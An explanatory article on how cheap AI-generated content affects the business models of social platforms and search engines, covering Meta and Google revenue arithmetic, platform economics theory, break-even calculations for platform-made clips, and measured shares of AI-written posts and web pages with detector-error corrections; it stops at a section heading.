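# How AI-generated content changes the business of social platforms and search engines

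## How content platforms make money, and what cheap content changes

A content platform is a service that shows people material made mostly by others and earns money from advertising, subscriptions or commissions. Examples include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Spotify and stock photo marketplaces. Google Search is also one, since its pages have long consisted mainly of links to other people's websites. Generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video from a short instruction, affects these businesses in two ways. It makes content cheap to produce, so platforms receive much more of it and can produce some of their own. It also lets AI assistants, which are chatbots or agents such as ChatGPT or Gemini, answer questions without sending people to any website.

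What a company gains or loses from cheap AI-generated content depends largely on distribution, meaning control over which content reaches which people through a feed, search page, app or assistant. Incumbents such as Google (which owns YouTube) and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) already hold a large share of it. Because of how they earn money, their natural strategy is capture, which means getting people to make and watch AI-generated content on the incumbent's own service so that the revenue and data stay there.

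### What a feed and a search page earn

A feed is a scrolling list of posts that software selects for each user. The platform places advertisements among the posts, and its advertising revenue is the product of four quantities:

revenue = users × time per user × ads shown per unit of time × price per ad

This equation is true by definition, so any change in revenue has to come from one of the four factors. Meta publishes enough figures to check it. In the second quarter of 2026, its apps had 3.60 billion users on an average day in June, 3 percent more than a year before (Meta, 2026). Ad impressions, the number of times it showed somebody an ad, rose 14 percent, and the average price per ad rose 12 percent. Multiplying 1.14 by 1.12 gives 1.277, which matches the 28 percent growth in revenue, to $60.80 billion. Since the number of users hardly grew, most of the extra impressions came from showing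 each person roughly 11 percent more ads. *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that prices rose more than impressions in the third quarter, by 14 percent compared with 10 percent, and that advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the $64.60 billion total revenue.

A company partly controls how much time people spend on its platform and how densely it shows ads. *Facebook is Dead; Long Live Meta*, which Ben Thompson published in his business newsletter Stratechery after Meta's results for the second quarter of 2025, describes these as dials Meta can turn. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, had attributed that quarter's faster growth in ad impressions mainly to people spending more time on video and the feed, and to a lesser extent to changes in the number of ads on Facebook. Thompson's blunter interpretation was that Meta had pushed more short video at its users and shown them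 more ads. This strategy has a limit, because more ad space tends to hold down the price of each ad. When Instagram began selling ads in Stories in 2018, impressions grew faster and the price per ad grew more slowly.

The same article quotes a court filing in which Meta said that people spent 7 percent of their time on Instagram and 17 percent of their time on Facebook viewing posts from friends. They spent most of their time on video, increasingly on short videos that Meta's recommendation software picked from accounts they did not follow. AI-generated videos fit more easily into a feed like this than into a feed of friends' news. Meta's plan to add AI-generated content to its feeds builds on a change that was already far along.

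Search makes money in much the same way, with queries in place of time. Advertisers mostly pay per click, so revenue is queries × paid clicks per query × price per click. In the third quarter of 2026, paid clicks rose 8 percent from a year earlier and the average price per click rose 4 percent, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), which takes the figures from the quarterly report of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Together these increases make 12 percent, which matches the growth in "Google Search and other" revenue, to $63.35 billion, in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet also counts clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and its app store, so the measure covers a little more than search.

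### Who pays, and who has the power

Viewers and searchers pay nothing in any of this. Economists explain the pattern with the theory of two-sided markets, in which a platform has to attract two groups who want to deal with each other. Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, listed businesses that treat one group as a loss leader and earn from the other. Makers of game consoles sell cheaply to players and charge the developers. Free television, newspapers and web portals court an audience and charge advertisers for access to it. In the basic model a platform charges buyers p<sub>B</sub> and sellers p<sub>S</sub> for each transaction, bears a cost c, and makes a profit of

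(p<sub>B</sub> + p<sub>S</sub> − c) × D<sub>B</sub>(p<sub>B</sub>) × D<sub>S</sub>(p<sub>S</sub>)

where each D is the proportion of that group willing to deal at its price. The two proportions multiply. If one of them falls close to zero, so does the profit, however eager the other group may be, and it can therefore pay to let one side in for nothing.

Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, later made the definition exact. A market is two-sided if moving part of a fixed total charge from one side to the other changes the number of transactions. Shifting a sales tax between the shop and the customer has no such effect, because the price of the goods adjusts to offset it. Viewers and advertisers have no price between them that could adjust. A fee of two cents per video would drive viewers away, and advertisers would have no practical way to refund it.

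Content platforms also have to satisfy a third group, the creators, and some pay them a revenue share, which is part of the money each piece of content earns. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a mathematical model of a service like YouTube or Facebook, uses the standard arrangement, in which the platform keeps a fixed fraction as commission, the creator gets the rest, and both earn more when viewers are more engaged. Real arrangements vary widely. Music services divide a common pool of royalties among all songs, so they have a particular problem with AI-generated songs, whose royalties leave less for the others. Instagram gets most of its posts for free, and Google has mainly sent websites visitors rather than money.

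Thompson's *Aggregation Theory*, published in Stratechery in 2015 and now a common way to think about internet companies, offers one explanation for why creators and publishers accept such terms. It divides a market into suppliers, distributors and users, and argues that when supply is abundant, whoever controls demand has the power. Printed newspapers once controlled the main way to deliver articles and advertisements in their regions. Because delivery was scarce, they could also take charge of the writing and keep the advertising profit. The internet made delivery free, and dealing with each customer separately came to cost almost nothing. Articles, songs and videos became abundant, but good ways to find them were scarce. A company that provides a good way to find them gains users. Suppliers then join on the company's terms to reach those users, which improves the service and attracts more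 users.

Thompson narrowed the idea in 2017 in Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators*. He defined an aggregator as a company that has a direct relationship with its users, has no marginal cost (the cost of serving one more user), and can win new users more cheaply as more suppliers join. Netflix qualifies only at the lowest level because it must buy its shows, and a richer competitor can outbid it. Google and Facebook are at the highest level because users, suppliers and advertisers all come to them at practically no cost.

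On its face, generative AI should strengthen such companies, because each supplier matters less as supply becomes more abundant. But one critic of aggregation theory objected that it contains little new and that supply and demand have always mattered equally. In Stratechery's *The Problem with “Aggregation Theory”, Demand at Scale, Supplier Power and Value*, Thompson replied that the critic in effect agreed with him. The objection still has some merit, because a service with nothing worth watching soon has no demand to control, and Netflix shows how much such a company's strength depends on whether its supply is really interchangeable.

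Doug O'Laughlin, a technology analyst, made a more specific objection in January 2025, which Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. AI models use costly computing every time they answer, so O'Laughlin concluded that marginal costs are back and the era of aggregation theory is over. Thompson replied in April 2026 that chips cost far more than the electricity to run them, and their owner will keep them busy in any case. The real cost of a task is the other task the same chips could have done. Microsoft, for example, missed investors' expectations for its cloud business because it had kept chips for its own products. Thompson argued that Meta, which had no cloud customers to turn away, gave up less than its rivals by using computing power to serve consumers. The same video can therefore be cheaper for one company to generate than for another, though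 the computing is still not free. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's costs were 68 percent higher than a year earlier, while its revenue was 26 percent higher.

### Two ways to lose an audience

If power comes from controlling demand, the threat to an incumbent is losing users' attention. It could lose that attention to a rival service where people make and watch content, or to an AI assistant that people go to first.

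In the court filing, Meta said that the rise of TikTok had stalled its growth and that it had developed its recommendation software for short video in direct response. Losses to a rival can be hard to see at first because people can belong to several platforms at once, which Rochet and Tirole call "multihoming". A person with four video apps on a phone can move an hour a day from one to another without closing an account, so the first app keeps the same number of users while the time per user falls.

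In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app in which people made short AI videos and watched each other's. It topped the download charts, but it was expensive to run, and OpenAI closed it within seven months. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, Thompson explained why it had looked like a threat to Meta, which owns Instagram. Instagram had responded to earlier rivals by copying their features, including Stories from Snapchat and short video from TikTok. People made the content in both cases, so it fitted easily into the existing app. AI video might not fit as easily if users dislike seeing it among real people's posts, and a new app whose feed is openly AI-generated wouldn't have that problem.

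The assistant can divert users before they reach a platform. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to mend a tap has not typed a query into a search engine or opened a video app, so the later factors in the revenue identity don't apply. The assistant also selects which sources to draw on, if it shows any. A company that used to distribute other people's content then becomes one of many suppliers, which is the weak position by Thompson's reasoning. In principle, the assistant is a more serious danger than a rival video app, because the app takes some of a user's hours, while the assistant can come between the user and every other service.

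It had not yet shrunk Google's search business by the third quarter of 2026. According to Xinhua, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years and credited the company's investments in AI. Google also keeps the users who switch from Search to its own assistant, Gemini, which Pichai said had 1 billion users.

### Why incumbents want the content on their own services

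Capture defends against both dangers and has other attractions, most obviously more content to place ads beside. Thompson argued that more content benefits the companies with the most popular distribution, and counted this among his reasons for optimism about Meta until Sora made him doubt it. Deloitte, the consultancy, predicted that generative video could help social platforms win a greater share of digital advertising. This benefit is easy to overstate, because ad space depends on how long people watch. If a feed already holds more video than anyone could watch, another million clips add no ad space unless some of them keep people watching longer. The gain must come from variety, with new clips serving tastes that no human creator had served.

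Platforms that share revenue have a second motive, which is to pay creators less. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, built a model of a marketplace that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, along with AI-generated work from a system trained on both. Where the platform does not have to pay for training data, its profit is

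(1 − α)DP + D<sub>AI</sub>P<sub>AI</sub>

Here α is the creators' share of their own sales, D is the demand for their work and P is its price. The last two symbols are the demand for AI-generated work and its price. The platform keeps only part of the revenue from creators' work but all of the revenue from AI-generated work, so it has a reason to steer customers to the AI. In the model it doesn't steer all of them there, because a creator who sells nothing cannot cover her costs and leaves. Her work is then no longer available for training, and the AI gets worse. The platform therefore prices human work so that even the weaker creator stays in business.

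If the platform must share its AI revenue with the creators whose work it uses, both creators end up better off and consumers worse off. The weaker creator can live on her share of that revenue, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales, and she loses all of them to the AI. The whole mechanism depends on the assumption that the platform's AI earns nothing without these creators' work, which is reasonable for a specialist picture library but much less so for a company with a strong general model.

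Other models also suggest that paying creators as little as possible is not always the most profitable choice. *Strategic Content Creation with Age of GenAI* (2025) raises the concern that AI-generated content draws attention away from human work and leaves creators with less reason to invest in quality. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) offers a remedy in which the platform pays extra for human work that passes a revenue threshold. In its simulations, the extra pay brought in more valuable human content, kept the service from filling with repetitive material and raised the platform's profit.

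Data is a third motive. A platform has to infer what people want from what they linger on in a feed, whereas a person who types an instruction into a video generator states it directly. The generator's owner can record the instruction, the discarded attempts and the posted version, while a platform that only receives the upload gets just the posted version. Posts are also useful for training models, and Luo and colleagues name Reddit and Meta as platforms that require users to grant the right to train on their posts as a condition of taking part.

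Finally, an incumbent may want to keep a rival from gaining an audience. The investor Chris Dixon described one way new networks start as "come for the tool, stay for the network", a phrase Thompson recalls in writing about Sora. Instagram attracted its first users with photo filters and let them post the results on other networks, but over time most came to share on Instagram itself. A video generator could attract users in the same way. An incumbent therefore has a reason to offer one even at a loss, because people who make videos on a rival's service may start watching videos there too.

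### When a platform-made clip pays

The following example uses hypothetical numbers to show how much a platform saves by not paying creators. Suppose a clip gets V views and earns r in advertising per view. Generating the clip costs the platform g. If a human creator makes it instead, the platform has no production cost but pays the creator a share s of the revenue.

The platform earns Vr − g from its own clip and Vr(1 − s) from the creator's. Subtracting the second from the first leaves Vrs − g, the payment it avoids less the cost of generation. At equal views, then, the platform-made clip wins only when

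V > g / (rs)

Suppose g is $0.40, r is $0.004 ($4 per thousand views) and s is 0.45. The threshold is then 0.40 / (0.004 × 0.45), or about 222 views.

| Views | Advertising revenue | Platform earns from its own clip | Platform earns from a creator's clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.004 | −$0.396 | $0.002 |
| 100 | $0.40 | $0.00 | $0.22 |
| 222 | $0.89 | $0.49 | $0.49 |
| 1,000 | $4.00 | $3.60 | $2.20 |
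| 10,000 | $40.00 | $39.60 | $22.00 |

Two hundred views is not many for a clip that a large feed recommends, but the threshold applies to the average across all the clips the platform generates, including the failures. Suppose the platform spends $40 generating a hundred clips, and one gets 10,000 views while the others get none. It earns $40, which only covers what it spent. If creators had uploaded those clips instead, the platform would have kept $22 and paid nothing for the ninety-nine that nobody watched.

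The first row of the table shows a personal feed, in which software generates each video for a single viewer. Each clip costs forty cents in computing and earns four tenths of a cent in advertising. The cost would have to fall a hundredfold for the clip to break even. For it to be more profitable than a creator's clip, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 222, to less than a fifth of a cent. If a clip is shown to thousands of people, the same forty cents becomes a negligible cost per view.

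The threshold is proportional to the cost of generation. It is 22 views at four cents a clip and about 2 views at 0.4 cents. If the cost fell tenfold again, generating a video for a single viewer would be the cheaper choice. A video feed that looks unviable one year may therefore become viable a few years later with the same audience. Text is already much cheaper to generate because a short written answer takes far less computing than a video, which helps explain why a search engine can afford to write a new answer for one person.

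The threshold depends on the creators' share as much as on the cost. As s approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit because there is less payment to avoid. A service that gets its posts free never saves money by generating clips, so its reason for doing so must be viewing time, data or keeping rivals out. A platform can also profit from AI-generated content without generating any itself. If a creator makes a clip with another company's software, the creator pays the cost and the platform still earns Vr(1 − s).

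The example's main weakness is that it gives both clips the same number of views, when viewers may not watch both kinds equally. Suppose the platform's clip gets only a fraction k of the V views that the creator's would have had. The platform then earns more from its own clip only if V exceeds g / (r(k − (1 − s))). With k at 0.8 the threshold rises from 222 views to 400, and with k at 0.6 it rises to 2,000. With k at 0.55 or below, the platform earns less from its own clip however large V is, because the missing views cost it at least as much as the creator's whole share. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* includes a similar effect, a "credibility discount" that viewers apply to content labelled as AI-generated.

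Opinion surveys give some reason to expect a discount. In an American survey that Deloitte published in March 2025, 53 percent agreed that online creators who use generative AI are not authentic, and 76 percent wanted creators to say when they use it. But what people watch doesn't always match what they say they approve of, and k could be greater than one for a clip that suits its viewer unusually well. The example also treats each clip separately. In a feed, a bad clip can make a person stop watching, and the platform then loses the revenue from ads that person would have seen next.

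## Counting AI-generated posts on LinkedIn, TikTok and the open web

At least three measures describe how much of a platform's content is AI-generated. The supply share is the fraction of newly posted items that are AI-generated. The exposure share is the AI-generated fraction of what the platform shows users, and the consumption share is the fraction of viewing, listening or reading that goes to AI-generated items. Suppose people upload 100 videos to a service, and half of them are AI-generated. The feed shows the human-made videos 900 times and the AI-generated ones 100 times. Viewers watch a human-made video for 18 seconds on average and an AI-generated one for two seconds. The supply share is 50 percent, the exposure share 10 percent and the consumption share about 1 percent.

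AI-generated content's share of consumption matters most for advertising revenue, which depends on how long people stay, but outsiders can rarely measure that share. The music service Deezer publishes figures for both uploads and listening. For text and video, most counts measure how much AI-generated content is posted or shown to users. Many come from companies with something to sell, and most rely on detection software that makes mistakes.

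### Posts on LinkedIn, Facebook, X and Reddit

The largest recent counts of social media posts come from Pangram and GPTZero, two companies that sell AI detectors. Each offers a browser extension that checks posts as the user scrolls and marks those it classifies as AI-written. The companies add up the results.

*AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026), a July report by Pangram's chief executive, covers 1,002,627 items from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. The items came from users who had agreed to share their data since the launch of Pangram's extension on April 24. The sample includes replies but excludes items of 50 words or fewer. Pangram's software classified 13.8 percent of the items as fully AI-generated. Among items of more than 250 words the figure was 25.7 percent, and on LinkedIn it was over 40 percent.

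LinkedIn supplied a third of the items and 62 percent of those that Pangram flagged as AI-generated. Together with the overall rate, this implies that about 26 percent of LinkedIn items of any length were AI-generated, well below the figure for long posts. Reddit's rate was only 4.4 percent, largely because replies made up 72 percent of its items and people wrote 98 percent of those. Among Reddit posts that started a discussion, the rate was 11.6 percent.

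GPTZero's sample is much larger. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), published in December, covers 43 million distinct posts that users had scanned between February 23 and October 31. From July to October, the detector flagged 18 percent of posts on five social networks as AI-generated. The rate was 42 percent on LinkedIn, 25 percent on Facebook, 13 percent on X, and about 5 percent on Reddit and YouTube. The rate was also higher for longer posts, at 38 percent for those between 1,000 and 2,000 characters.

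The trend in these figures is harder to interpret than the level. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reports that GPTZero's overall rate rose from 10 percent in February to 19 percent in July and then held steady. But the February figure covers only LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the July figure also includes Facebook and YouTube, which may explain part of the rise. The rate for LinkedIn alone, which avoids that problem, rose from about 30 percent in March to 42 percent in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). The extension's users may also have changed in those months.

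404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* presents Pangram's data as evidence of what people see. That is largely fair, since the data exclude spam that no extension user came across. But both companies count each post once, however many people saw it. The result is therefore somewhere between a supply share and an exposure share, which would weight each post by its views.

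The people in the sample also chose to install an AI detector. Spero told 404 Media that this makes the figures a lower bound, because such people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI-generated text. One GPTZero user, a software engineer in Manchester, said in the Deccan Chronicle story that he doesn't open or read flagged posts. A feed that learns from his behaviour should show him fewer of them. But the figures could also be too high, because people whose feeds are full of AI-written posts have the most reason to install a detector. The extensions also miss what people read in phone apps. GPTZero offers its tool for the Chrome, Edge and Firefox browsers, and scans posts only for logged-in users.

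GPTZero and Pangram both profit when people worry about AI-written posts. The web page for GPTZero's scanning extension, *AI Vision*, has carried the headline "Today, 14.4% of the internet is AI". That figure comes from about 3 million texts on a handful of platforms. Below the headline, a clock counted down the five years until the internet would be "100% AI", next to an invitation to install the extension. The clock extrapolates past growth, although the overall rate GPTZero measured had stopped rising in July. 404 Media disclosed that Pangram had once advertised with it.

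Independent figures for social networks are scarce. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 2.4 million posts directly from Medium, Quora and Reddit. Their sample therefore doesn't rely on self-selected users and comes closer to measuring what is published, but the data end in late 2024. LinkedIn could count both posts and views, but it gave no figure in its statement to 404 Media about Pangram's findings. It said it works to reduce "low quality, automated or generic content".

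### Videos shown to new accounts

The most widely quoted counts for video come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. In June 2026 it reported that almost 60 percent of the videos TikTok served to new users were AI slop, a pejorative term for AI-generated content that seems careless and mass-produced. The News International's *60% of TikTok's feed is now AI slop, report finds* (2026) adds that this was three times the rate Kapwing had found earlier on YouTube, which would be about 20 percent.

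These exposure shares describe what a new account sees. The account has no history, so the platform has to guess what its owner might like, and the results show what the recommendation software does by default. Someone who has used TikTok for three years may see a much larger or smaller share of AI-generated videos. According to The News International, TikTok serves more of these videos to people who show interest in them, and users can also raise or lower the amount in their settings.

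Kapwing's figure for new accounts may reveal little about TikTok as a whole, because it is compatible with very different overall shares of AI slop. For example, if new accounts received 5 percent of all the videos TikTok showed, and slop made up 60 percent of their feeds but 20 percent of everyone else's, it would account for 22 percent of all videos shown. If slop made up 70 percent of everyone else's feeds, the overall share would be about 70 percent.

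Kapwing also looked at 100 videos under the hashtag #cartoonkids and judged only three to be human-made. The sample is too small and specialised to reveal much about TikTok, though a result of 97 out of 100 is unlikely to be due to chance. It shows what is available under one hashtag, but not how long children watch it. Calling a video "slop" also involves a judgement of quality, so a carefully made AI-generated film might not count. Kapwing has a commercial reason to publish striking figures about video, since they advertise the company to people who make videos.

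### Articles, pages and whole websites

Several groups have measured how much of the open web is AI-generated, and their results range from 10 to 50 percent. Much of the difference comes from what they count.

Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies appear in search results, counts newly published articles. Its first study examined 65,000 web addresses and found that AI-generated articles had briefly outnumbered human-written ones before the two became roughly equal, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). For a May 2026 update, Graphite ran three detectors on more than 55,000 randomly selected addresses. The articles had to be at least 100 words long and published between January 2020 and March 2026, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken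 human writers online* (2026) reported that the AI-generated share had stayed near 50 percent for more than a year. Graphite's business depends on content marketing, and GPTZero describes itself as a partner in the work.

The closest academic counterpart is *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), by Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, who sampled new websites from the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, they ran Pangram's detector on English-language sites from 33 monthly intervals between August 2022 and May 2025. Like Graphite, they measured how much AI-generated text is published, not how much is read.

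Other studies covered all the pages online at a given time, old and new. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives much of the public web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from the same archive and corrected for detector errors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites by testing 15 pages from each.

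| Study | What it counts | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New articles, blog posts and listicles | Early 2025 to early 2026 | About 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
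| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | About 24% |
| He and Govindan | English-language websites with mostly AI-generated prose | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

Pages published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are very unlikely to be AI-written, and the Pew study's estimate of the share of AI-written pages more than triples when it excludes them. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a publication date that software can read, and the Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than small shops do.

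The mix of old and new pages also helps explain why Graphite found a plateau while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If half of all new articles continue to be AI-generated, the share of the whole web will keep rising towards half as new pages accumulate. That alone would not make the growth speed up. The acceleration may come from pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as those of small businesses.

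Visokay and colleagues found that most of the growth came from obscure sites. They ranked websites by PageRank, which measures a site's importance by how many other important sites link to it. In August 2026, AI-generated text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and on 27.5 percent in the least central group of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The share was 29.5 percent on .com sites and 5.8 percent on .gov sites.

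This gives a rough way to estimate exposure from supply. A site's PageRank represents the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. Over the whole study period, the most central group accounted for about 4 percent of the pages but 30 percent of this reader's time. Weighting the August 2026 figures in this way would lower the overall share from 24 percent to between 15 and 21 percent. Real people don't follow links at random, and many now arrive from a search engine or a feed.

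Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan entered 10,000 titles of how-to articles into Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and examined the sites in the top 20 results. AI-generated prose dominated 13.6 percent of the sites they could classify, and about two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site. This is evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show which results people clicked. The rate is lower than on the web as a whole partly because the search results date from 2025 and the wider sample from 2026. He and Govindan consider both figures lower bounds, because their free detector misses text from the newest models.

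### What detector errors do to a count

A detector can miss AI-generated text or wrongly flag human writing. Let T be the true-positive rate, the proportion of AI-generated items that it flags, and F the false-positive rate, the proportion of human-written items that it flags by mistake. If the true share of AI-generated items is p, the flagged share q has two parts:

q = pT + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives the true share:

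p = (q − F) / (T − F)

GPTZero's overall figure for July to October was 18 percent. If its detector caught 90 percent of AI-generated posts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human ones, the two kinds of error would almost cancel out, and the true share would be 17/89, or about 19 percent. If it instead wrongly flagged 5 percent of human posts, the true share would be 13/85, or about 15 percent. The table applies these hypothetical error rates, and a set with more misses, to GPTZero's figures for individual platforms.

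| Platform | Flagged share | T = 90%, F = 1% | T = 90%, F = 5% | T = 70%, F = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and YouTube | 5% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| Facebook | 25% | 27% | 24% | 35% |
| LinkedIn | 42% | 46% | 44% | 59% |

False positives affect the estimates most where AI-generated posts are rare. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, all the flagged posts on Reddit and YouTube could be human-written, while the estimate for LinkedIn would hardly change. Where AI-generated text is common, the posts the detector misses have a larger effect. At any of these error rates, LinkedIn would still have far more AI-generated text than Reddit, as long as the detector works about equally well on both.

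The false-positive rate, F, cannot be higher than the flagged share, q, because a useful detector flags AI-generated text more often than human text. Pangram flagged at most 1.9 percent of Reddit replies, so it wrongly flagged at most about 1.9 percent of the human-written ones.

Spero puts Pangram's false-positive rate far lower, at about 1 in 10,000, and independent tests give this some support. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on a large collection of human and AI-generated text and found that Pangram almost never mistook one for the other. It also remained largely accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words, where the other detectors' results, including GPTZero's, varied. Visokay and colleagues ran a newer version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when almost no online text was AI-generated, and it flagged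 two.

Missed AI-generated posts are a bigger concern. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 caught about 87 percent of English text from older AI models. If the version in the extension performed similarly on social media posts, the true share of AI-generated posts would be about 16 percent, compared with Pangram's overall figure of 13.8 percent.

Free detectors do worse, especially on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Pangram's open version to flag 1 percent of human text in a standard test collection. On archived pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of those in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language, apparently because it reacted to the sites' templates. They used these old pages to estimate the false-positive rate for each kind of page, and known AI-generated text to estimate how much the detector missed. *A Large Scale Social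 Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to old political comments on Reddit and YouTube. Several research detectors produced considerable false positives and flagged liberal comments more often than conservative ones.

The correction may also account for much of the gap between the two studies of Common Crawl. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of English-only pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, more than three times Pew's 10 percent, although both studies used Pangram's open detector. Pew reported the flagged share without correcting it. About 1 percent of its pages from before ChatGPT were flagged, so F was about 1 percent. For Pew's result to match the higher estimate, its T would have to be about 28 percent, much lower than the 72 percent that Visokay and colleagues measured for fully AI-generated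 English text, although they used a different threshold. Visokay and colleagues also excluded very short pages. Their estimate is probably the best current one for the whole web, but it differs from Pew's by much more than its margin of error of about one percentage point.

### Writing that is partly human

Even a perfect detector would not settle how much content is AI-generated, because many people write with AI. One person may dictate an argument and let a chatbot write it up, while another writes every sentence and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar. LinkedIn itself offers a button for improving a draft. Human and AI writing lie on a continuum, so anyone counting AI-generated posts has to decide how much AI involvement qualifies.

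Counting mixed content as AI-generated can double the result. Of the long articles that Pangram scanned on X, 23.9 percent were fully AI-generated and another 22.9 percent were mixed, so the AI share is either 24 or 47 percent. GPTZero uses different categories. *We're Launching AI Vision to Catch AI-Generated Content Across Social Platforms*, published when GPTZero launched its extension, lists four labels: Human, AI Detected, AI Polished and Mixed. GPTZero's December count uses only three categories, with 18 percent AI, 3 percent mixed and 79 percent human.

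The web studies also differ in what they count as AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues include text that a person wrote and an AI model edited. He and Govindan deliberately exclude it. To test their method, they had AI models polish the text of 328 human-written sites. The method wrongly classified at most three of these sites as AI-dominated in each trial. Pew used a detector that scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated) and counted every page that scored at least 0.2.

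Detectors' results differ most on text that people write together with AI models. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 English essays and scientific texts of this kind. In the median text, the model had produced 77 percent of the words or word fragments. Pangram's open detector flagged 94 percent of the texts, while Binoculars, a free detector, flagged 34 percent. On fully AI-generated English text, the two had caught almost the same share, 72 and 73 percent.

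A platform's definition of an AI-generated post should depend on what the company wants to learn. It might count only posts that took almost no human effort if it wants to know how much of this content competes for space in its feed. If it wants to know how many users depend on AI writing tools, it would also count human drafts polished with AI.

### Where "90 percent of posts" comes from

The claim that 90 percent of online content is AI-generated has at least two sources. The older is a 2022 report by the European police agency Europol, which estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, according to Axios's article on Graphite's first study. None of the measurements of the web comes close to that figure, even among new articles.

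*90% of social media posts are now AI-generated* (Miller, 2026) is the source of the more recent claim, which Miller attributes to a Media and Journalism Research Center study of 40,000 public posts on LinkedIn and Facebook. Miller, who runs an organisation for small-business owners, writes that people created nine out of ten posts "using AI", but doesn't say how the researchers chose the posts, which detector they used or what counted as using AI. A broad enough definition might include asking a chatbot for ideas. If the claim is about AI-written text, it is hard to reconcile with GPTZero's figures for the same two platforms. For 90 percent to be right, GPTZero's detector would have to miss more than half of the AI-generated posts on LinkedIn and over 70 percent of those on Facebook.

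Smaller exaggerations arise when writers drop a figure's qualifications. In summarizing Hutchinson (2026), *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* gives Pangram's estimate as 41 percent of LinkedIn posts, but Hutchinson's article correctly says 41 percent of long posts. Pangram's data imply about 26 percent for all LinkedIn items over 50 words. Similarly, The News International turned a finding about new TikTok accounts into "60% of TikTok's feed" in its headline.

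## Meta: adding AI-generated content to Facebook and Instagram

GPTZero flagged a quarter of posts on Facebook as AI-generated. Meta penalises accounts that post junk in bulk there, but it also wants more AI-generated content in its feeds, preferably made with its own software. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has been telling investors this since 2024.

### What Meta promised investors

On Meta's earnings call in October 2024, Zuckerberg said the company would add "a whole new category of content" to its feeds, which AI would generate, summarise or assemble from existing material. A year later, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he described two earlier eras of social media. People first saw posts from friends, family and accounts they followed, and then Meta added posts from creators they did not follow. He said AI would now supply "yet another huge corpus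 of content".

Meta had expanded its promise again by July 2026. In the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that two new models, Muse Image and Muse Video, would open up a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". Personalisation is the ambitious part because a clip made for one person is the least likely to cover its cost, as the break-even example showed.

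Zuckerberg was describing the future. His list of the models Meta had released in the previous month included Muse Image but not Muse Video.

Reports of the next call, in October 2026, centred on a different product, a personal agent also called Muse that carries out tasks for its user. Meta had launched it in August. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. According to EconoTimes, Zuckerberg estimated that about a quarter of them used it on a typical day, mostly for shopping, and that their average purchase was above $200. That would be roughly 2.5 million daily users, or 0.07 percent of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day.

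Meta named commerce fees and subscriptions as possible sources of revenue from the agent, neither of which depends on people watching AI-generated videos. The computing is still expensive. According to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a Chinese report on the call, Zuckerberg planned to make Muse use computing ten times more efficiently within a year and hoped for large profits within several years.

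### What became of Vibes

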